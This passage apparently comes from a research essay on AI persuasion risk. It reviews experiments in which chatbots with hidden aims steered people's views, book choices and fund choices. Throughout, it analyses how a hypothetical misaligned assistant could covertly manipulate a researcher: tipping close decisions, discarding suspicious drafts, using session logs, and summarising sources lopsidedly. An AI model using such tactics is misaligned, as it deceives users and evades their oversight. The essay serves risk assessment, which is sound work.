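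Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this kind of selection on real people. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the predictor selected one. This added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect of two openly available models, but only about 0.6 points to that of leading commercial models of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies may have varied less (a smaller σ in the formula), which would leave the predictor less to choose between. The best of 12 replies lies about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so if each conversation is treated as a single choice, r × σ was about 1.4 points for the open models and 0.4 for the commercial ones.

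Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how well AI could predict a particular person's reactions. They built AI imitations of individual people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to the people and their imitations, covering 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and the imitation's was about 0.20, compared with about 0.15 when the model was given only demographic facts such as age and political party, and 0.08 when it was given no information about the person.

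This is an imperfect stand-in for r. Peng and colleagues predicted answers to questions, not the effects of messages. Their correlation also measures how well a model predicts differences between people on the same question, whereas a manipulator needs to predict how different messages would affect the same person. They note that an earlier study reported a much higher correlation when calculating it across questions for each person. A system could do well on that measure just by knowing which arguments work on nearly everyone.

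That general knowledge may currently account for most of the models' persuasive effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models information about the person they were talking to, persuasion increased by only 0.43 points on average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the wider evidence on personalisation as mixed, with gains of around 3 points in some studies and little or nothing in others.

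The calculation covers only one way capability could help. A more capable system might write better messages on average, which would raise the effect without any selection, or plan a series of messages that work only together. The effects of messages also may not follow a bell curve. If one message in ten thousand touches a private fear and has an enormous effect, the formula will understate what a very large search could find.

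### Reasons to expect limits

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. He thinks we evolved mechanisms of "open vigilance". With these, according to De Gruyter Brill's description of the book, we weigh a variety of cues so that we can guard against harmful beliefs and still change our minds when the evidence is good. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them, and communication would collapse. *The evolution of trust*, strategy+business' review of the book, adds that listeners also keep communication mostly honest by damaging the reputations of people who send unreliable messages. Mercier's evidence includes the failures of mass persuasion, from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns, according to UNE's abstract of a talk he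 gave, also titled *Not Born Yesterday*.

We can infer little about the researcher from those failures, because a propagandist sends the same message to millions of strangers, while her assistant answers what she has just said, and she has chosen to consult it. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* makes a related criticism, that humans did not evolve among mass media, so the record of propaganda has little bearing on how our abilities to persuade and deceive each other evolved. The review still accepts that record as some evidence that people are not easily swayed. It also quotes Mercier on what does change minds: "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". After a year of good work on her papers, a misaligned assistant would have earned her trust and demonstrated its expertise, and most of its arguments could be sound.

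A stranger who claimed to be a doctor without his wallet once talked Mercier out of twenty euros. Once he had accepted that the man was a doctor, Mercier explains, lending him the money made sense and calling him a fraud would have been awkward. Similarly, if the researcher accepts that the assistant is trying to help, following its advice about what to read makes sense. The metacontract makes objecting less awkward because it treats objections as a routine part of the work. But her objections will mostly concern particular claims about housing, and she could win many of those arguments without ever doubting the assistant's purpose.

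Reputation also gives a user some protection. She could abandon an assistant she caught misleading her, and its developer might retrain it, so a misaligned system would have a reason to avoid getting caught. This counts against the claim in *Artificial Influence* that AI systems lack the reputational concerns people have, but it doesn't protect her from manipulation that nobody notices. Mercier also observes that deceit is hard work, since a liar has to invent a story, keep it coherent and make it fit what the listener knows. That difficulty limits human liars, but a more capable system would find these tasks easier.

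A second reason for doubt is evolutionary. People have been persuading and resisting one another for as long as they have had language, and those who did it well probably left more descendants. Skill at advanced mathematics never brought that advantage. Machines may therefore have much less room to surpass us at persuasion than at mathematics, and may take longer to do so.

This is a good reason not to infer social skill from mathematical skill, but it doesn't show that humans are near the limit. Natural selection favours those who do better than their rivals without giving up too much else, which can stop well short of the best possible. It also shaped our defences against other people. When a colleague sends the researcher a long, careful reply, the effort is some evidence that the colleague takes her question seriously. An assistant can write the same reply with almost no effort, yet it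 may win just as much trust. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that leading AI systems did better than experts, so human skill is evidently not the limit, at least in text.

A third reason is that human behaviour is noisy. Whether an argument persuades the researcher may depend on how she slept or what a friend said at lunch, and even a very intelligent system can't predict events it has no information about. This noise keeps r well below 1 in the selection formula.

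Random variation protects a user much better in one exchange than over many. In poker, luck often decides a hand, but the better player wins over thousands of hands. Suppose each exchange moves her view an average of 0.1 points in the assistant's favour, with random variation of 1 point. Nobody could detect that push in one exchange. If the effects lasted and added up, after 400 exchanges the expected shift would be 40 points and the random variation only 20. Real beliefs change less neatly, because effects fade and she will meet other evidence, but the randomness that hides a small push still doesn't cancel it.

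### Why a slight advantage may be enough

A manipulator may need only a modest advantage if it can choose where to use it, even though the concession is about very smart AIs. Mercier notes that when brands are almost identical, shoppers respond to trivial nudges, such as a product's position on the shelf. He thinks this is reasonable because the choice hardly matters to them, although it matters a great deal to the companies. The researcher makes many choices of this kind, and may have to pick between two equally good datasets or several defensible definitions of affordable housing. If the assistant always recommends the option that makes rent control look worse, it never has to overcome a firm belief. She will find nothing wrong with any single recommendation, but together the recommendations could decide what her paper concludes.

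This argument applies almost as much to a careful user as to a careless one, because checking each step reveals no error. But it supports only a limited version of the first premise. Tipping close decisions could change the result where the evidence is mixed, but it would not get her to accept a claim that good evidence clearly contradicts. That would take much greater persuasive power or control over the evidence she sees.

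A manipulator that can reach many people can also choose the most susceptible. The arithmetic of selecting messages applies to selecting people too, so if susceptibility follows a bell curve, the most susceptible of 1,000 people will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. This helps a fraudster, or an AI system looking for any human accomplice. It matters much less for the researcher, who was not selected for her susceptibility and has taken precautions. However, the assistant can wait until she has a deadline or turns to a subject she knows little about, and it will not have to wait long because she consults it every day.

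The assistant should also get better at predicting the researcher after months of work with her, since it could have a record of which arguments she accepted and which she challenged. The metacontract's logs and notes preserve some of this record between sessions, so a manipulator could use this safeguard against sycophancy to learn what she tends to miss.

Nobody has shown how useful such a record would be. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models at most a person's initial opinion, an explanation of it and nine background facts. Peng and colleagues found that the full set of more than 500 answers predicted new answers hardly more accurately than 14 demographic facts did (0.748 against 0.746, where 1 is perfect). But neither team gave a model hundreds of examples of one person reacting to arguments about one subject. A long collaboration would provide such examples, and they are much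 closer to what a manipulator needs to predict.

The researcher is guarded and must not notice the manipulation, so the assistant has to discard every draft that would make her suspicious. The formula can represent this as a smaller number of drafts to choose from. If one in ten of the assistant's 1,000 drafts would pass, it chooses the best of 100, and with r at 0.3 its gain falls from 1.0 to 0.8 points. If only one in a hundred would pass, the gain falls to 0.5. The loss would be greater if the most effective messages were also the most likely to make her suspicious, and greater still if the assistant often misjudged what she would notice.

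## What single-session experiments have measured

Several large experiments have measured how much an ordinary conversation with a current AI system influences people, which the selection formula doesn't estimate. In some, AI systems and humans argue for the same political positions, and the experimenters compare how much each influences the people they talk to. Others are closer to the housing researcher example, because the experimenters give the AI an aim that the participant doesn't know about.

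### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four experiments that a team from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities ran between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then matched each participant with an AI system, a human persuader or a control chat, in which ChatGPT-4o discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The team did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. Participants then rated the same position again.

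The control chat is there because people's answers can change between two ratings even when nobody tries to persuade them. If agreement rose by 14 points after conversations with the AI and by 1 point after control chats, the AI's effect would be 13 points. The table gives the effects for the human persuaders and the AI's lead over each group.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
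|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points on average. The experimenters helped its strongest opponents, the debaters, by letting them vote on which positions everyone would argue for, paying them to research those positions for about eight hours, and offering prizes of up to £1,000. The team estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and the best of them still came 4 points below the AI's average.

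Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among better-informed participants, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among less informed ones. These figures compare the AI with humans, so they don't measure how far the AI moved well-informed people in total. The housing researcher also knows much more about rent control than a member of the public who follows the news, and none of these experiments tested persuasion of specialists on their own subject.

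### Where the AI's lead came from

The evidence suggests that the AI won for a simpler reason than understanding its listeners better than a world champion debater did. A win through better understanding would support the idea that cleverer systems will have more power over people.

The team first tried to improve the humans. Forty-three of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. Measured separately within each experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that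 pools three experiments.)

Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed worked better. The AI normally sent 294-word messages in under a second, while the debaters sent 54 words after about a minute and a half. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

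The most likely explanation is the number of fact-checkable claims made per conversation. The AI made about 37 without the limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in their average effects. When an analysis controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI made no detectable difference.

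Participants' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. With the limits in place, people rated the AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Both ratings fell by about 12 points, while their rating of how well it understood them fell by only 7.

The limits changed the AI's speed, message length and number of claims together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of claims. The team had also instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, because earlier research had found that strategy the most effective. This may partly explain why the volume of information mattered so much. An AI instructed to probe for a listener's insecurities might succeed or fail for other reasons.

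Still, the AI's lead came largely from its ability to write quickly, so it is not evidence of deep insight into the listener. A system could write quickly without being any cleverer than the debaters. This weakens the experiments as support for the first premise behind the concession, that greater capability brings the power to manipulate. It also means a system could have a considerable advantage over human persuaders before it is far more capable than its users in general.

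Whether this advantage involves manipulation depends on why making many claims persuades people. They could be responding to reasons, either because each claim adds a little to the case or because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to them. But they might also assume that a case with many arguments is strong without weighing them. An AI that relied on this would be exploiting a mental shortcut, as in the earlier case of the eighty claims. The team could not tell these explanations apart, so the 13 points could reflect mostly honest persuasion or a good deal of manipulation.

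The results on accuracy are more worrying. An automated system extracted the claims from each conversation and checked them by searching the web. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' belief that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly with people feeling they had learned a lot.

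However, participants had little chance to investigate, because they were in a live conversation that ended automatically if either side was inactive for four minutes. The result suggests that people cannot reliably recognise false claims just by reading them. These experiments didn't test how well the metacontract's rule of opening each source would work.

### Donations, and what remained months later

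The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The experimenters instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

The AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person compared with a control chat, while the canvassers increased them by about 7 pence. People also rated the AI higher on all seven ways the team thought a persuader might encourage giving, including arousing emotion and helping people plan their donation. These uniformly higher ratings are hard to interpret, because people who have just been convinced may rate everything about their partner more highly.

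The experiment shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond answers on a rating scale. But 21 pence is a small sacrifice for a cause most people already approve of. Getting someone to give up a month's salary, or act against their own values, would be much harder.

In September 2026, the team contacted its participants again. On the policy questions, 2,782 people gave new ratings 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

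The remaining 1.9 points are some evidence that participants had not just been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, but the conversation originally moved people seven times as far. The earlier calculation, in which 400 tiny pushes add up to a shift of 40 points, assumed that effects last. These results suggest that they mostly fade unless something renews them.

An assistant that a researcher consults every day could renew its persuasive effects as they fade. Even a temporary effect could be enough if she acts before it fades. If the assistant persuades her on Monday to drop a dataset and she submits the paper on Friday, the submitted paper will omit the dataset even if she would have changed her mind by the following spring.

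### Assistants with a hidden aim

In the policy experiments, participants could presumably see which side their partner was on and discount what it told them, whereas people who use an assistant with a hidden aim don't have that information.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes experiments in which Google DeepMind gave its Gemini 3 Pro model hidden aims in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements. The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India. In the investment task, participants believed they were trying out a new platform and had to divide a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. The model had been instructed to promote one of the two funds.

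The researchers compared three conditions. In one, they told the model to pursue its hidden goal with specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal without the tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. People in the control group read a set of cards instead of talking to an AI. The cards also favoured one side, so comparisons with this group measure what the model added to one-sided information.

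The team measured propensity by having a second language model check the replies for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, invented urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when that model was given only the hidden goal. These figures cover only the policy conversations, because the team had not checked the second model's accuracy on other subjects.

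The 8.8 per cent matters because nobody had asked for those tactics. It probably understates how much manipulation took place, because the list of cues doesn't include the secret, systematic selection of evidence for one side, which the working definition counts as manipulation. Neither figure measures how often a model would adopt a hidden aim without being given one, since the researchers supplied one in both conditions.

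More manipulative cues did not reliably produce more influence. On policy, both versions of the model changed people's beliefs more than the cards did. On investments, both were better than the cards at reversing people's preferences and at getting them to stake part of a real bonus. The two versions did not differ significantly on any of these measures. The version instructed to manipulate did better only at strengthening preferences people already had.

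The results were different in the health task. The version with only a hidden goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's preferences, while the version told to manipulate reversed more preferences than either of the other two. The researchers suggest that safety training made the model duller on medical subjects, and participants rated it as more repetitive there. The cards were also unusually persuasive in this task, which would make any AI look weaker by comparison.

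Some cues may have backfired. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on participants' surroundings. These correlations are weak evidence, because the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting, and the researchers did not correct for the number of associations they examined.

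Propensity and efficacy therefore need separate measurements, as the researchers conclude. A developer that trains its model to stop making appeals to fear would improve its propensity score but might leave its efficacy score unchanged. Results from India also usually differed from those in the UK and the US, which is a reason not to generalise from any single group.

A smaller experiment had a similar result about tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that did far more than the person needed, or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three assistants, and rated them again. The first assistant tried to help,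 the second had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of incentive plus manipulation strategies from psychology.

In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13 per cent with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60 per cent with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the helpful assistant, 35.8 per cent in its abstract and 28.3 per cent in its results, both well below 60 per cent.

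Giving the model a list of psychological strategies made no clear difference to how often people switched. The hidden incentive may matter much more than the tactics, or the model may already have used effective tactics without the list. The result doesn't show that skill at manipulation is unimportant, because a list of strategies may not make a model more skilful.

Between 76 and 87 per cent of participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. Sabour and colleagues did not ask directly about ulterior motives, but some participants raised them unprompted. In the financial scenarios, 13 per cent did so after talking to the assistant with only a hidden incentive, and 29 per cent after talking to the one that was also given strategies. The strategies may therefore have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

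This experiment had no group who decided without AI. Part of the gap between the helpful and manipulative assistants comes from the helpful assistant's good advice, so the gap overstates how much worse off people were with a manipulative assistant than with none. The decisions were also imaginary, and people may think less hard about a pretend purchase than a real one and so defer to the assistant.

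### Steering people towards a product

Two experiments from 2026 used real choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) at Princeton University asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book they expected to receive. Participants picked from about 5,500 popular titles, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The experimenters secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who chose without any steering would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

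The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how accurately they later identified the books the system had promoted. Accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and it counts as zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
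| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide the fact | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but a large one when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. A warning at the start and a visible label on each sponsored book reduced the chatbot's success by only 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

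If chance would produce 20 per cent, open promotion added about 41 points and hidden promotion about 21, so hiding the promotion roughly halved its effect. The selection formula represented this trade-off between concealment and effect as a smaller number of drafts to choose from. The remaining effect was still considerable, and only 15 per cent of the people who met the hidden version reported any bias.

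The models seldom lied outright. They described sponsored books at greater length and in warmer language, connected them to what the reader had asked for, and attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. In conversations where a model played down the alternatives more, people were more likely to choose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues point out that this is only an association, because the models chose their own tactics as each conversation developed.

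An assistant summarising studies of rent control could likewise give the researcher a full paragraph on each study that supports its preferred conclusion and a single cautious sentence on each of the others. Every sentence might match its source. She would notice the pattern only by comparing the two groups of summaries, which is harder when she approves one source at a time.

The main weakness of the Princeton experiment as evidence about manipulation is that the chatbots only influenced a close decision, and participants lost little. The sponsored books were chosen at random from lists of readers' favourites, so many people who followed the chatbot probably got a book they liked. When the experimenters offered a dollar in place of the book, roughly a third of participants in every condition kept the book. After learning which books the system had promoted, a net share of about 5 per cent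 of those who had met a persuasive chatbot switched from keeping the book to taking the dollar.

It is harder to persuade people to choose something that is plainly worse for them. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this at the University of Bayreuth with a choice that had a correct answer. Investors decided how much to pay into a savings plan in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A took 2 units from each contribution and 9 per cent of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from each contribution and 3 per cent of the final value. Because both funds grew at the same rate, the better one was whichever kept more of each contribution:

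amount kept = (contribution − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

For a contribution of 100 units, Fund A keeps 98 × 0.91, or about 89 units, and Fund B keeps 94 × 0.97, or about 91, so Fund B is better however the index performs. Fund A is better for a contribution of 45, and the two are equal at about 67. Investors could have worked this out with a calculator, but the fees make the choice look like a real trade-off.

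Without advice, 64 per cent of investors chose the better fund. The share was 87 per cent when they were advised by a chatbot with secret instructions to promote the better fund, and 34 per cent when its instructions were to promote the worse one. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small and fast model, which had identified the better fund in 99 per cent of trials when the experimenters simply asked it to.

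This fills a gap left by the policy experiments, because no good argument supported the worse fund. Some of the advice may have been true, such as a remark that one fund had the lower final fee, but it misled people about which fund would leave them with more money. The assistant could do the arithmetic, which most of the people it advised hadn't done, and it didn't need to be far more capable than them to mislead them.

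Disclosing a conflict of interest did not help investors. In another condition, they learned that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that another participant, acting as the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. They did not know which fund would earn it. When this chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35 per cent of investors chose the better one, almost the same as before. Human advisers who earned a commission were less effective at misleading people, and 49 per cent of their clients chose the better fund. Greubel and colleagues also tested people who worked as financial advisers. These professionals came closer to the AI's effectiveness but did not match it, though the comparison was too small to be conclusive.

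The investors had real money at stake, but not much. Given the experiment's fees, growth rates and payments, choosing the worse fund cost someone less than 9 pence on average, however much they invested. They did not know the difference was so small, but they knew the whole task would pay only a few pounds. Many may reasonably have decided to follow the chatbot rather than spend several minutes on the calculation.

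### How the participants differed from a careful user

The low stakes probably made people easier to steer in all these experiments. The housing researcher will defend a choice between two novels much less carefully than a conclusion her reputation depends on. So the results are probably a better guide to how she makes the many minor choices in her work than to whether an assistant could overturn her main conclusion.

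The participants also had no history with the systems they talked to. Long use might make the researcher easier to steer, for the reasons already given, but it would also give her time to notice the assistant's habits and become more sceptical. A single conversation cannot show which effect is greater.

Some experimenters restricted participants' use of outside information. Researchers at Princeton asked participants not to search the web for more information about the books, and Google DeepMind barred people from leaving the browser window during its experiments. These restrictions kept outside information from affecting the comparisons, but they also meant that participants who failed to notice they were being steered had little to go on besides the conversation.

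None of the participants were following rules of their own. The nearest equivalents were the Princeton warning and the disclosure of the bank's interest, and neither clearly reduced the AI's influence. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that knowing an assistant might have an agenda will protect them. But a warning alone doesn't give people a way to act on it. If the investors had made it a rule to calculate each fund's cost before asking for advice, most could have found the right answer on their own.

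## What happens over weeks and outside experiments

Studies of single conversations can't show whether small influences build up when someone consults the same assistant every day. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with people who used a chatbot over two months and found that covert persuasion barely changed their political views. Other writers have argued that AI systems have changed few minds outside experiments. If they are right, the results against champion debaters may be poor evidence of how much power an assistant has over its user.

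### A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks

Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group used a custom-built chatbot. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's existing view of it, without disclosing that this was its purpose.
- Another group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

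The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. If one standard deviation were 25 points on a 100-point scale, the effects would be about 1 and 9 points. On a policy question with two possible answers, they were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

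The covert effect could easily be zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, or less after adjusting for people's earlier answers. But a large average effect is unlikely, because the top of the range is about 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect of one open conversation.

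Kalla's experiment came closer to the housing researcher's situation than any earlier one. Participants talked to a hidden-aim assistant for weeks, and the policy came up only when a conversation led to it. If small pushes simply added up, as in the earlier calculation, one would expect a much larger effect than Kalla found.

However, the chatbot could influence only people who brought up the policy. The average effect across the whole group is therefore a product of two numbers:

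average effect = share of people who heard the arguments × effect on each of them

The table shows, for different shares, how large the effect on each of those people would have to be to produce the average that Kalla measured.

| Share who heard the arguments | Effect on each of them (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

The covert arguments may have been about as effective as the open conversation if only a tenth of participants ever discussed the policy, but they had almost no effect if everyone did.

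Timing probably explains part of the difference too. The covert arguments could come at any point in the eight weeks, while the open conversation came at the end. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If effects fade steadily at about that rate, arguments spread evenly over eight weeks would keep, on average, a little less than half their strength by the end. That would reduce 0.36 to about 0.17, still five times the covert effect. The rest of the gap must be because the covert arguments were rare, weak, or both.

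Kalla emphasises that chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations, and concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. That is reasonable for voters, most of whom seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, but the researcher asks hers about rent control nearly every day. The small effect should give her little reassurance if it was small because the subject rarely came up, and much more if people heard the arguments repeatedly and kept their views.

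The experiment also gave the chatbot a harder task than a misaligned assistant might choose. The chatbot always argued against what the person already believed, whereas an assistant could focus on influencing the researcher's close decisions. Kalla measured political attitudes, such as views on rent control, which might not change when an assistant influences a decision to drop a dataset. The chatbot also waited for its subject to arise, but a system that planned across sessions could raise it.

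Finally, one experiment with one chatbot can't show how the effect would grow with capability. It is good evidence, though, that just giving a chatbot a hidden persuasive aim does not give it much power over the average user's politics over two months.

### Why so few minds seem to have changed

Following John Zaller's 1992 work, political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both steps when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaign methods. In one of the paper's experiments, according to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for an immigration policy, and others talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which either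 posed as a human or identified itself as an AI.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports the team's estimate that a chatbot would persuade a voter for between $48 and $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Although the text costs almost nothing to produce, the saving is limited because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which a campaign has to pay whether a person or a chatbot writes the messages.

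Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments. But he argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, whether it is used for good or bad purposes.

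Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections that November. One campaign that had AI chatbots text voters reported that 1.7 per cent replied. Suppose everyone who replied moved by 13 points, the AI's average effect in the experiments on British policy. The average shift across all the voters contacted would be only about 0.2 points.

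Karthik Tadepalli adds that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which he calls far from powerful. That is two or three voters in every thousand contacted. But an hour is a long time to text with a campaign, and the conversations in the experiments typically took 14 minutes. The figures are better evidence that people ignore political texts than that the chatbots were bad at persuading those who answered.

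Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that. He reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans would have done better than the polls predicted, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. However, polls miss for many reasons, nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and a four-point miss could hide a one-point persuasive effect. Most importantly, the advertisements don't test conversation with an AI, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model.

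Tadepalli also cites foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that easily generated text does not attract an audience. But OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and successful ones may be harder to detect. Similarly, Tadepalli says he sees many automated accounts online and no sign that they persuade anyone, but he would not count an account that passed for a person.

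He attributes the gap to the unusual conditions of experiments. Participants volunteer their attention to long conversations full of information, treat the AI as trustworthy, and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Outside experiments, people can walk away, and they often distrust whoever is trying to persuade them.

At least one experiment counts against the idea that AI changes only weakly held views. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, cites work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent, a reduction that persisted two months later. People are supposed to be especially stubborn about such beliefs, but conspiracy theories may be unusually easy to argue against because the evidence is so one-sided.

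*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. This addresses the doubt that people in experiments merely say they agree. The participants had still agreed to talk to an AI, so the experiments leave open whether people would pay attention to one outside a study.

### How good current systems are at persuasion

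Linch's article for the research organisation Forethought gives an overall estimate on a scale of four levels: the median human, the median professional doing their own job (such as a salesperson making sales), the best humans, and systems meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways. Linch places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional, with moderate uncertainty.

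Linch is estimating something much broader than debating skill, so the estimate can be consistent with the finding that AI systems beat champion debaters. The article's definition of persuasion includes building relationships, capturing attention, inventing ideologies and deceiving people, as well as arguing a case in a text conversation. A system could be excellent at argument and mediocre at most of the other skills.

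The estimate relies more on Linch's overall impression of real-world effects than on the experiments, which is defensible because the experiments cover a narrow range of tasks. But real-world effects depend on how often people use AI to persuade, whether the models comply, and whether anyone listens. A highly persuasive system that few people use for persuasion would have as little visible effect as an unpersuasive one. Linch acknowledges that both experiments and current uses may understate how persuasive the latest models can be. For example, researchers who follow ethical rules can't let a model threaten people or lie freely to them.

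For the researcher, the dispute about attention matters less than the dispute about skill. A campaign has to find her and persuade her to listen, but her assistant already has her attention because she opens it and asks it questions. The Media Online's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people consult chatbots daily. The computer scientists who wrote it built a chatbot that recommended products without disclosing that these were advertisements. They tested it with 179 people who were using chatbots for everyday tasks. The advertisements influenced product choices, and most participants did not recognise the manipulation. These people had come for something else, such as a diet plan, so nobody had to attract them to a sales pitch.

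Many users also seem to accept what they are told. In *40 million messages: what do people ask ChatGPT?*, the broadcaster Al Jadeed reports a Rutgers University study of 3.9 million conversations that about 74,000 people in the United States had over a year. Users disputed the answers in 1.6 per cent of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for supporting evidence in 0.22 per cent.

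These rates don't show that users believed everything else they read. Some would have checked elsewhere, and many questions about government are routine, such as how to renew a passport. The researchers also caution that their participants may not represent American users generally. Even so, someone who followed the metacontract's rule of double judgment would behave very differently from the people in this study, so average results may overstate how easily an assistant could influence her, at least on matters where she raises a challenge.

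There is little sign so far that a leading commercial assistant strongly steers its users in one political direction. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) gives preliminary results from a Princeton study of 167 people in five states with close Senate races. Participants put the same questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, with its memory of them switched on and then off. Memory changed the political slant of the answers by more than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. The change leaned slightly towards the user's own party (by 0.08 standard deviations), but that lean could be due to chance.

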